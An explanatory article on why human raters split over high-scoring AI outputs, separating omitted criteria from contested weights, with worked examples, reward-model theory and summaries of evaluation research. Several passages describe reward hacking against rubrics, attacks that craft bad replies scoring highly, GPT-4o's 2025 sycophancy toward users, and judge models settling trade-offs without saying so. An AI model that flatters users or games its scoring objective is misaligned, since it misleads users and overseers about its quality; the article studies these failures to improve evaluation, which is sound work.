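# Omitted Goods and Contested Weights in AI Outputs That Divide Reviewers

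## What a split verdict on a high-scoring output can mean

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems need to tell good outputs from bad ones many thousands of times, too often to ask a person each time. They use an *objective*, a rule that takes an output, such as a reply to a user's question, and returns a score. Developers train systems to score highly on the objective and use it to compare versions. People still review samples of the outputs, and sometimes they disagree about one that scored near the top, with some accepting it and others rejecting it. The objective may leave out something that the rejecting reviewers care about. Or the reviewers may all care about the things the objective measures, but some may give one of them more weight than the objective does. The split may also have a more ordinary cause, such as a tired reviewer clicking the wrong button.

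### Objectives, criteria and raters

Some objectives are *rubrics*, checklists that a person or a language model applies to an output item by item. Others are *reward models*, which learn from past human judgments to predict a score for a new output. A written policy becomes an objective as soon as somebody turns it into scores. Any kind of value that an output can have more or less of, such as accuracy or privacy, is a *good*. A good that the objective lists is a *criterion*, and its *weight* is how much it counts in the total. The usual arithmetic is a weighted sum:

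total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

Here sᵢ is the output's score on criterion i and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. A reward model produces one number, usually without listing these scores and weights, and any weights it applies are implicit in its parameters.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, a response that fails a critical criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones, so a high total does not imply a good result on everything that matters.

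*Raters* (also called reviewers or annotators) are the people who judge outputs, and a *split* is an output that some raters accept and others reject. Splits are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two large collections of human judgments in which several people assessed each pair of replies. Preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. Standard reward models favoured one reply on those pairs about as firmly as on pairs where raters agreed, so the score is little help in predicting a split.

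### Searching for high-scoring outputs that people reject

Training is a search of this kind, because optimising an incomplete objective tends to reduce the goods it leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this happens in a simple model. Researchers also run this search deliberately before training starts.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model as an attacker to write an answer that is meant to satisfy every item on a rubric and still be bad. A second model, the verifier, grades the answer, and only answers with full marks go further. A separate judge then checks that the fault is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. If so, a repair step rewrites the rubric until the bad answer loses marks, and the attacker tries again. Some rubrics are missing a criterion. For example, a rubric that checks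 only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. Other rubrics have a criterion that is too vague. One asked for a definition of convergence without saying what the definition had to contain, so a wrong definition passed. Over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two replies 77.1% of the time on average, against 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go.

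The gap between score and quality can be large. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses questions that the available evidence cannot settle, so answering honestly means admitting that. In one recorded example, an answer that asserted a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than the honest answer.

A reward model has no checklist to attack, so Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use its scores to guide the writing. They start with a language model that has learned reversed preferences, so it tends to write replies people reject. At each step, they take its most likely next words and choose one based mainly on how highly the reward model scores the text so far, and partly on fluency. They aim to produce a reply that people would reject but the reward model scores highly.

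Pathmanathan and Huang require that the reply belong *unambiguously* to the rejected kind, and RubricArmor uses a single judge's verdict. Both methods are therefore designed to find outputs that are simply bad, not outputs on which reasonable people disagree. Finding outputs that divide people requires collecting several verdicts on each one and keeping them separate.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions against rubrics, then had three leading language models compare its answers with those of the model before this training. When the judges were given the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct. Since the same three judges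 gave both sets of verdicts, the reversal comes from the rubric. The rubric didn't match overall quality as language models judge it, but human raters might disagree over different things.

### A constructed example

Suppose an objective weights accuracy at 0.4, helpfulness at 0.4 and kindness at 0.2. A user asks for advice about lending money to a brother. Reply A gives good practical advice but also repeats private details about the brother's debts. In case one, raters compare A with reply B, which omits those details and is somewhat less useful as a result. In case two, they compare A with reply C, which is gentler but less practical.

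| Reply | Accuracy (0.4) | Helpfulness (0.4) | Kindness (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| B (case one) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| C (case two) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

In both cases, A scores 0.88 against 0.80 for the alternative, and six of ten raters choose A while four choose the alternative. Votes and totals alone can't distinguish the cases, which differ in why the four raters reject A. In case one, they object to the airing of the debts, for which the objective has no criterion. In case two, they accept the list of criteria but think kindness should count for more.

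### Five causes and their repairs

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes an earlier scheme that sorts the causes of disagreement into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) sort them into error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. "Subjectivity" is too broad for the loan example because it would cover both cases. A finer division separates omission, contested weighting, different readings, different thresholds and error.

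**Omission.** At least some raters care about a good that the objective does not score. In case one that good is privacy, and the repair is to add a criterion for it. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) documents real omissions, using twelve categories of harm drawn up with people with disabilities. The categories include pity and the reinforcement of anxious habits, neither of which is flagged by classifiers for toxic language.

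In **contested weighting**, raters accept the same list but disagree about how much each item should count, as in case two. More data will make the disagreement clearer but won't end it. Somebody has to decide whose weights to use, such as those of the majority or those of the people the output affects.

Raters may take the same words to mean different things. Some might assume that the user had just told the chatbot about the debts, so reply A reveals nothing, while others might read the reply as a disclosure. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) had native speakers of six languages annotate what Reddit comments imply, and found that apparent disagreements often reflected defensible alternative interpretations. Such splits call for clarification, and Harvey and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the instructions are vague, they need rewriting. If the item itself lacks necessary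 information, rewriting the instructions won't help, and the item needs more context or has to be removed.

Two raters can see the same fault and think it equally serious, yet have different thresholds for rejecting the output. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) models perception and scoring separately. Rater j perceives item i's severity, Vᵢ, as Vᵢʲ = fⱼ(Vᵢ). A second function gives the probability that the rater assigns a score of k or higher at that perceived severity. Raters may differ in either step, but only a difference in the second is a difference in thresholds.

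Kim and colleagues' data seem to show a difference in strictness. Four annotators' median harm ratings for prompts ran from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99). They often disagreed about individual replies, however. The fix is to calibrate, either with shared examples of what each score means or statistically. *VetScore* (2026) does this statistically for claims in answers to veterinary questions, estimating each claim's potential for harm and each annotator's strictness on a common scale. It found that the annotators' thresholds differed substantially. When a rater chooses between two replies, general strictness should largely cancel out because it applies to both. It can still decide the choice if the rater treats a certain fault as disqualifying above some level.

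A split verdict can be the result of error. A rater may misread, tire or click the wrong button, and the objective's own scores can be wrong too. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a weak verifier, the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The remedy is to check quality, for example by having each rater judge the same item again. Disagreement that remains after such checks is *persistent*, and careless mistakes are a poor explanation for it. Few papers report this repeat check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

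The causes can be hard to tell apart even with good data. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of experts who rated AI responses on mental health, one expert gave a 2 for the handling of boundaries in 163 of the 170 cases where another gave a 4. The paper presents this as a sign of fundamentally different standards. That may be right, but a stricter use of the same scale would also produce a steady two-point gap.

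### What the wrong repair does

If the developers in case one mistake the omission for a dispute about weights, they might give kindness more weight. A and B both score 0.8 on kindness, so B would gain no advantage and the debts would stay in the output. They might instead treat the four objectors as badly calibrated and train them to tolerate small disclosures. Reviewers would then agree more often, but the data would lose its only evidence of the missing criterion.

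In case two, the developers can make the opposite mistake by concluding that something is missing and adding a criterion for gentle tone. This criterion measures nearly the same thing as kindness, so C's score now counts one quality twice. The developers have given kindness more weight, favouring four raters over six, without anyone deciding that they should. Averaging the ratings isn't neutral either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* argues that when experts differ as systematically as those in its study did, the mean matches no expert's judgment.

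Treating every disagreement as error also harms annotators. Harvey and colleagues report that annotation managers have often mistaken low agreement for error and rejected the work of large numbers of annotators, who then went unpaid. If the task was ambiguous, the next group will disagree too. Better checking also has limits when the rubric itself is at fault. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, a stronger verifier cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on a seven-point scale, and the remaining loss is consistent with a rubric that has too few penalties for bad content.

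Some experimental evidence suggests that applying the same repair to every item can increase disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had groups rate the toxicity of online comments and the similarity of word pairs, and measured how unsure individual raters were about each item and how far the raters differed from one another. Extra context cut individual uncertainty by 25.7% for the most ambiguous tenth of comments and 21.4% for the most ambiguous tenth of word pairs. But giving extra context for every item also raised disagreement between raters slightly, by 3.54% for comments and 2.06% for word pairs. In a simulation, choosing the repair item by item lowered both individual uncertainty and disagreement, but the gain was not statistically significant once the items that needed no repair were included.

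### An omission as a weight of zero

The line between omission and contested weighting is less firm than the loan example suggests. If we add privacy to the objective as a fourth criterion with a weight of zero, A still scores 0.88 and B still scores 0.80, whatever their privacy scores are. But the four raters in case one now seem to disagree with the objective about the weight of a listed criterion, as in case two. Whether a split comes from an omission therefore depends on which list of goods we take as given. The natural choice is the objective's list from before the verdicts came in, since otherwise anyone could turn an omission into a dispute over weights by adding to the list afterwards.

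The two descriptions also differ in what the developers have to do next. If a good has a weight of zero, they can change the number, but if it has no criterion, they must first notice the good, define what counts as more or less of it, and score the outputs on it.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, fits both descriptions. The update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), evaluations before release generally looked good and users in small trials seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No evaluation before release specifically tracked sycophancy, so the case is an omission. It is also a problem of weights, because OpenAI believes that the changes, including a new training signal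 from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Both accounts can be true because the checks before release were separate from the signals used in training.

Raters' own lists have gaps as well. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down everything that mattered in choosing a business school, then showed them a longer list and had them tick the relevant objectives. On average, the 62 students with usable answers had already listed 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw them. Of these students, 71% had missed at least one of their own five most important objectives. So the six raters who chose reply A may never have thought about the brother's privacy. If they switch to B when someone points it out, they had overlooked a good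 that they and the other four both value. If they think it over and keep A, the missing criterion had hidden a disagreement about weights.

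## What accept and reject votes alone can prove

With enough votes on the loan advice, which split raters 6–4, a developer can tell which reply is ahead. Asking some raters twice will show how stable the disagreement is, and letting others abstain will show how many have no preference. But no number of these votes can show whether the objectors think a criterion is missing or want different weights.

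### How a reward model combines raters who differ

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two replies and picks one. Training gives each reply a score u, chosen so that the gap between two scores matches how often people prefer one reply to the other. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

P(a chosen over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The formula predicts an even split when two replies have equal scores, and 73% of votes for the higher-scoring reply when the gap is 1. It treats disagreement as random variation in the choices of people who share one scale of value. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies disagreement caused by *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives as input. If a company pools votes anonymously, hidden context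 includes each rater's identity and the importance they give to privacy in case one of the loan example, or to kindness in case two.

A reward model trained on accept and reject votes provably ranks replies by *Borda count*, a reply's average share of the vote across comparisons with all the alternatives. Training makes each reply's predicted win rates against the other replies add up to the same total as its actual win rates, apart from the effect of a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the ranking. Raising a reply's score raises all its predicted win rates, so a reply with a higher actual total must get a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random and a model flexible enough to give any reply any score.

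Borda count can depart from average value even when the majority gets every comparison "right". Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three options, called P, Q and R here:

| Reply | Value to 60% of raters | Value to the next 30% | Value to the last 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

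P beats both Q and R by 60% to 40%, and Q beats R by 90% to 10%. If each reply gets half a win against itself, P's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57 and Q's is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. The reward model therefore ranks Q first, although P beats Q head to head and has more than twice its average value. Without R in the comparisons, P would rank first.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to vote insincerely. If the 60% who love P pretended to prefer R to Q, Q's count would fall to 0.40 and P would win.

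Borda count and average value give the same ranking if, roughly, raters' departures from a reply's average value are independent from one reply to the next and follow the same distribution for every reply. Neither loan case is likely to meet these conditions, because raters who disagree about kindness will differ more over a very kind or very unkind reply than over a middling one, and the same goes for privacy.

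A different training method wouldn't solve the problem, because comparisons don't record how much a rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example in which one reply is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, while the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The vote is 50–50, and the first reply's average value is +1. If that reply is instead worth 1 and −3, the vote is still 50–50 but the average is −1. The loan example is ambiguous in the same way. If each of the ten raters values their preferred reply one point above the other, A is ahead by 0.2 points on average. If the four who object to A care three times as much as the other six, A is behind by 0.6.

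Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an experiment in which the hidden context was the criterion used to label each comparison. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some labels record which of two replies is more helpful and others record which is less harmful. They had a language model relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion, so that the prompts did not reveal which criterion had been used. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so in 3.7%. Training on both gave 25.1%, a compromise between the two criteria that nobody had chosen. They also built reward models that predict a spread of scores for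 each reply.

### What a forced choice hides

A reward model reduces the votes to one score per reply, but the votes themselves might hold more information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much. In their model, a rater comparing two replies may prefer A (+1), prefer the alternative (−1) or have no strict preference (0). Each rater has a stable type, z, which covers lasting values but also habits such as reading the instructions in a particular way. Let m(z) be the chance that a rater of type z answers +1 minus the chance that they answer −1. It is 1 for someone who always prefers A, −1 for someone who always prefers the alternative, and 0 for someone equally likely to go either way. Three quantities then describe the whole group's response to a comparison:

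- **Average direction, μ**, is the mean of m(z) across raters.
- **Persistent disagreement, τ**, is the variance of m(z) across raters. It is 0 if all raters have the same tendency and 1 if half of them always choose A and half never do.
- **The share with no strict preference, α**, is the average chance of a 0.

The same algebra works for a verdict on a single output, with +1 for accept, −1 for reject and 0 for unsure.

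Many interfaces offer no way to answer 0. Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters without a preference then choose as if by tossing a fair coin, which makes A's share of the vote (1 + μ)/2. If the 6–4 split holds across the whole population of raters, A's share is 60% and μ is 0.2. Their first theorem proves that anonymous forced choices fix μ and nothing more. The same votes are compatible with every combination of α and τ that satisfies

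α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

With μ at 0.2, the share without a preference could be anything from 0 to 0.8, and persistent disagreement anything from 0 to 0.96 − α. These three populations all produce a 60–40 vote:

| Population | Forced votes | Raters who contradict their own earlier answer | Votes with an abstain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering: every rater picks A 60% of the time | 60–40 | 48% | 60% A, 40% alternative |
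| Firm camps: 60% of raters always pick A and 40% never do | 60–40 | 0% | 60% A, 40% alternative |
| Mostly indifferent: every rater has no preference 80% of the time and otherwise prefers A | 60–40 | 48% | 20% A, 80% abstain |

Each population calls for a different response. Averaging makes sense if the raters are wavering, but if they are split into firm camps, it overrides a stable minority. If most raters are indifferent, the developers should ask a better question. Yet Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses anonymous forced choices to tell two such populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. More votes don't help, because both populations produce votes with the same probabilities.

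Many real datasets have this limitation. HateXplain contains 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the 950 posts in its test set on which the annotators disagreed. On 42.6% of them, the only disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive". This fits the idea that annotators have different thresholds for hate, but they concede that three labels per post can't separate different thresholds from noise, since a 2–1 split could come from one person misreading the post. If 60% of annotators always choose "hateful" and the rest always choose "offensive", three randomly chosen annotators will split 2–1 on 72% of posts. The rate is the same if every annotator chooses "hateful" 60% of the time and "offensive" otherwise.

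Muhumuza and colleagues also have some evidence beyond the labels, because annotators highlighted the words that justified their choices. Among pairs who chose different labels on these boundary posts, 58.2% shared more than half of their highlighted words, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Inattentive misreading is a poor explanation for those pairs' disagreements. But the highlights don't show whether the same annotator would give the same label again.

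### Asking the same rater twice

To measure persistent disagreement, researchers can put the same comparison to the same rater twice and record that both answers came from one person. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater's two answers are independent draws with the same average, m(z). The product of the two answers then averages m(z)² for that rater. Averaging over all raters and subtracting μ² gives the variance of m(z), which is τ. The result is easier to use as a pair of disagreement rates:

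two different raters disagree at the rate (1 − μ²)/2

one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer at the rate (1 − μ² − τ)/2

Persistent disagreement, τ, is therefore twice the gap between how often different raters disagree and how often raters contradict themselves. In the 6–4 split, two different raters disagree (1 − 0.04)/2 = 48% of the time. If raters who see the comparison again contradict themselves 10% of the time, then τ = 2 × (0.48 − 0.10) = 0.76, and the maximum for this split is 0.96. Most of this disagreement is stable, because raters would contradict themselves 48% of the time if the split came only from wavering that they all shared.

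At least two quite different populations could produce these figures. In one, 61% of raters prefer A, 39% prefer the alternative, and each rater votes for the other option by mistake about 5% of the time. In the other, half the raters always choose A, 30% always choose the alternative, and the remaining 20% have no preference and guess. Repeat votes can't distinguish these two populations, but they do limit how many responses can come from people without a preference. Once τ is known to be 0.76, that share is at most 20%, down from 80%.

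The calculation depends heavily on the two answers being independent. Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are and inflates τ. A delay between the two answers helps. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes asking again after a delay as the standard way to measure an annotator's consistency, and notes that it takes time and money.

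But raters can change during the delay. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that two annotators scored 250 Estonian texts for subjectivity and later scored them again. Their second-round scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first ones. The two seem to have moved closer together between rounds, whereas the theorem assumes that each rater's tendencies stay fixed. If votes behaved like this, and researchers compared disagreement between raters in the second round with each rater's changes since the first, the formula could give a negative τ, which is impossible for a variance.

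Changes of mind can also follow a pattern. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the causal function of each, then do it again months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places both times, but the labels differed because they ran through much the same sequence starting one step apart. This was one reader on an unusual task, but researchers who treated each label as an independent draw would mistake a shift like that for many separate errors.

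Removing a few bad raters probably won't solve inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much raters' judgments of harm varied within a theme, compared with random answering. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually, with no clear divide between good and bad raters. The formula for τ allows for this variation because m(z) can take any value between −1 and 1.

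### Letting raters abstain

The share of raters with no strict preference, α, is simpler to measure. Raters get a third button for "no preference", and α is the proportion who press it. The average direction, μ, is then the share choosing A minus the share choosing the alternative. If a fifth of raters have been guessing, as in one of the populations above, the 60–40 vote becomes 50% for A, 30% for the alternative and 20% abstaining, and μ is still 0.2.

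However, an abstain option doesn't reveal τ, because a 50–30–20 result could come from fixed camps or from raters who all waver in the same proportions. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and abstentions together determine all three quantities, but neither is enough alone. If raters can abstain on both occasions, the data also show whether the same people tend to abstain each time and whether they lean towards one reply when they choose.

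Without an abstain option, inferring even the average direction requires assuming that undecided raters are equally likely to choose either reply. Suppose four raters prefer A, four prefer B, and two have no preference but click whichever reply comes first. If A comes first, it wins 6–4 even though opinion is evenly divided. Saravanan and colleagues show that forced votes don't determine μ if nobody knows how undecided raters choose.

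A single abstain button still combines several kinds of answer. One rater may think the two loan replies are equally good, while another can't judge them without knowing whether the user had already mentioned the brother's debts. With separate buttons for these answers, the developers could count how many raters need more context. Skipped items need their own code too. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. Much of this annotator's apparent disagreement with the others came from the blanks, which are neither a "no" nor an "unclear". The same paper found differences between annotators that recurred from item to item, which can't be detected in a dataset without annotator identifiers.

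### How many votes it takes

Ten votes are far too few for any of this. By Saravanan and colleagues' error bound, a 6–4 result gives a 95% interval for μ of 0.2 ± 0.86, which doesn't even establish which reply most people prefer. The bound is deliberately cautious, but no reasonable method would yield much from ten votes. The simplest estimate of τ is also too low on average by (1 − μ²)/n, where n is the number of forced votes. This bias is about 0.1 with ten votes, though a standard correction removes it.

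The paper also calculates how many responses are enough to choose the right course of action for every item. The developers set a cutoff for τ and another for α. They ask for better feedback if α is above its cutoff. Otherwise they cater to different groups if τ is high, and average the votes if it is low. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any item's true τ or α and its cutoff, Q the number of items and δ the acceptable chance of any mistake. With ln for the natural logarithm, these numbers per item are sufficient:

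| Type of response | Sufficient number per item | With Γ = 0.1, Q = 1 and δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous forced votes | (128/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) | 61,280 |
| Pairs of answers from the same rater | (32/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) | 15,320 |
| Votes with an abstain option | (2/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) | 958 |

Few developers will collect 15,000 repeated answers about one reply, but that figure comes from a worst-case guarantee, and much smaller samples worked in the paper's simulations. Each of 360 simulated items had 512 forced votes, plus up to 64 repeat pairs and 64 votes with an abstain option. The three kinds of response together reliably identified the right action, while forced votes alone did no better than chance. The simulated raters followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the simulations test the mathematics but not whether real people answer independently the second time.

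Pooling items is cheaper because it requires only a few raters per output. Since τ is twice the gap between two disagreement rates, averaging those rates over a thousand outputs gives the average persistent disagreement. The developers would learn how much of the disagreement in their data is stable, but not which outputs it concerns.

### Why repeats can't separate omission from contested weighting

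Suppose the developers collect enough data and find that τ is 0.76. Random slips can't account for a figure that high. However, Saravanan and colleagues caution that persistent disagreement need not reflect different values, because raters may be using different rubrics or reading the task differently. A rater who always assumes that the user had already mentioned the debts will choose reply A every time, and so will one who has misunderstood the instructions and never finds out. Repeats therefore don't rule out every kind of error.

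Omission and contested weighting can also produce identical results. In case two, A is 0.3 ahead of C on helpfulness and 0.2 behind on kindness. A rater who adds up weighted scores will prefer C if kindness counts for more than 1.5 times as much as helpfulness. In case one, A is 0.2 ahead of B on helpfulness. If A is also 0.5 behind on privacy, which the objective doesn't score, such a rater will prefer B if privacy counts for more than 0.4 times as much as helpfulness.

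Suppose that in each case 39% of raters are above the relevant cutoff, and that everyone slips about 5% of the time. Both cases then give a 60–40 vote, 10% self-contradiction, no abstentions and a τ of 0.76. The data have the same probabilities in both cases, so the developers can't use votes, repeats and abstentions alone to determine whether to add a criterion for privacy or reconsider the weight on kindness. They need other information, such as how the two replies score on each criterion the objective already lists.

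## Testing whether any weights could explain a rejection

Suppose each of the ten raters also scores both replies on accuracy, helpfulness and kindness. For every rater who rejects reply A, the developers can check whether any set of weights on those three criteria could explain the rejection, given the rater's scores. If so, contested weighting may be the cause. Otherwise there is another cause, possibly a missing criterion.

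### How the test works

The test assumes that raters add up weighted scores, as the objective does. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, set it out for comparisons between two replies. For each criterion k, let xₖ be the first reply's score minus the second reply's score. With weights w, the first reply's lead is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Instead of fixing one w, the developers define a set W of *admissible weights*, meaning every weighting they are willing to consider. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The developers can add other linear limits, such as a minimum of 0.01 for each criterion. They then look for the smallest and largest leads that any admissible weights allow:

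lowest lead = min w·x and highest lead = max w·x, over all w in W

The first reply's lowest and highest leads over the second can each be found with a *linear program*, which minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum under linear limits. Standard software solves these quickly. If the lowest lead is above zero, the first reply wins under all admissible weights. If the highest lead is below zero, the second reply always wins. Otherwise, the criteria and limits don't determine which reply wins.

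Here is the result for the loan advice, using the objective's scores and a minimum weight of 0.01:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Kindness | Range of A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B (case one) | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.002 to 0.196 |
| A minus C (case two) | 0 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.193 to 0.292 |

In case one, A *dominates* B, meaning it is at least as good on every listed criterion and better on one. No positive weights can make B win, and even a rater who gave helpfulness no weight would see a tie. So different weights alone can't explain why four raters chose B. Unless they made a mistake, they probably either care about something that isn't on the list or would score the replies differently. The developers can check the raters' own scores to see which. If a rater agrees that A is more helpful and no worse on anything else, but still rejects it, the most likely explanation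 is that the list omits something the rater cares about.

In case two, C wins under any weights that put kindness above 1.5 times helpfulness. For example, weights of 0.4 for accuracy, 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.4 for kindness give C 0.88 and A 0.86. Different weights could therefore explain the rejection, but they may not be the real reason for it. C might be gentler partly because it doesn't mention the debts, and a rater who chose it to protect privacy would have given the same verdict. The test can rule out contested weighting under its assumptions, but can't confirm it.

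The answer also depends on W, the set of allowed weights. Pan and colleagues prove that narrowing this set can settle more comparisons but never reverses one already settled. If the developers required helpfulness to count for at least as much as kindness, A would beat C under all the remaining weights. But A would win only because of the new limit, and by imposing it the developers would take a side in the dispute between the raters. Pan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to declare any such limit and record which verdicts depend on it.

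Language models that act as judges often settle a trade-off without saying so. *TradeoffBench*, a test by Pan and colleagues, gave six models exact comparisons on five criteria, with instructions to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted. The models handled all the clear cases correctly but named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But when the instructions left the trade-offs open, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 44% of conflicts and didn't state its trade-off in two-thirds of those verdicts.

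### Several verdicts from one rater

A single verdict on a pair where the criteria conflict will always pass the test if the minimum weights are small enough. The developers only have to put nearly all the weight on a criterion that favours the chosen reply. Several verdicts from the same rater are more demanding, because one set of weights has to fit them all. Suppose a rater makes these two choices, with kindness equal throughout:

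| Pair | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | accuracy 0.6, helpfulness 0.8 | accuracy 0.9, helpfulness 0.6 | helpfulness more than 1.5 times accuracy |
| Second | accuracy 0.6, helpfulness 0.6 | accuracy 0.4, helpfulness 0.9 | accuracy more than 1.5 times helpfulness |

No weights satisfy both conditions, but the rater may still be consistent. They might refuse any reply with an accuracy below 0.5 and otherwise choose the more helpful one. A weighted sum can't represent this kind of *veto*, because it lets helpfulness make up for poor accuracy. Pan and colleagues note that their model doesn't cover vetoes, strict orders of priority or interactions between criteria.

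A rater whose choices fit no set of weights is weaker evidence of an omission than a rater who prefers a dominated reply. Vetoes and strict priorities on the listed criteria can't produce a preference for a dominated reply, because the other reply does at least as well on whichever criterion decides the choice. Some interactions between criteria can produce one. For example, a rater may like kindness in accurate advice but dislike it in inaccurate advice, where it makes the mistakes more persuasive. Given two equally inaccurate replies, this rater would reject the kinder one, even though it dominates the other and the list omits nothing.

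### Whose scores to use

Pan and colleagues applied the dominance test to MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters compared each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies. The raters recorded which reply was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful, and by how much, and then which reply they preferred overall. Pan and colleagues studied 4,847 judgments by the 80 raters with enough data, and in about 70% of them one reply dominated the other on the rater's own criterion scores.

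They then replaced each rater's scores with the average of the other three raters' scores for the same pair, but kept the rater's overall verdict. For a fair comparison, they counted only the 2,707 judgments in which one reply was dominant under both sets of scores and the rater had an overall preference. In a follow-up on 2,175 judgments, they also tried the scores of a single other rater, to check whether averaging was responsible for the result.

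| Source of the criterion scores | Verdicts against the dominant reply, of 2,707 | Same, in the follow-up, of 2,175 |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own | 16 (0.6%) | 12 (0.6%) |
| One other rater | not tested | 651 (29.9%) |
| Average of the three others | 780 (28.8%) | 590 (27.1%) |

Developers who had only the average scores would find that more than a quarter of these verdicts can't be explained by any positive weights, and they might well look for missing criteria. But nearly all these contradictions disappear when each rater's own scores are used, so most of them come from disagreement about how helpful, truthful or harmless the replies are. The remaining 16 are too few to show much, since one wrong click in about 170 verdicts would produce as many. Asking those raters again would show whether they meant their verdicts. In another 85 judgments, raters scored one reply as better on the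 criteria but called the two equal overall. Positive weights can't produce that either, though raters may disregard small differences.

MultiPref may have more omissions than this test detects. Its raters could not score privacy, for example, so a rater who objected to the mention of the brother's debts might have marked reply A as less helpful or more harmful. A would then no longer dominate B, the scores would fit the rater's verdict, and the test would not detect the missing criterion. The test can also miss omissions if raters pick a favourite first and then score the criteria to match. Using other people's scores creates a different problem, because ordinary differences in scoring then look like omissions.

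A smaller check avoids part of this problem. Pan and colleagues found 73 pairs on which all four raters agreed, for each criterion, which reply was better or that the two were equal. The criteria conflicted on 23 of these pairs, and raters had opposite overall preferences on seven of the 23. On four of those seven, the opposing raters had given identical scores, including for strength. Raters had no opposite preferences on the other 50 pairs, where one reply dominated or the two were equal. Contested weighting would produce this pattern, because weights only matter when criteria conflict. If omissions were common, some raters should also have disagreed on the 27 pairs that were equal on every listed criterion, where only an unlisted good could have given them a reason to choose. But four pairs are very few, and replies that match on all the listed criteria may be similar in other ways too.

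### Fitting weights to each rater

Pan and colleagues also looked for weights that would fit each rater's verdicts. They took up to four of a rater's earliest comparisons in which the criteria conflicted, and required the weights to reproduce every preference the rater had expressed. Such weights existed for 78 of the 80 raters.

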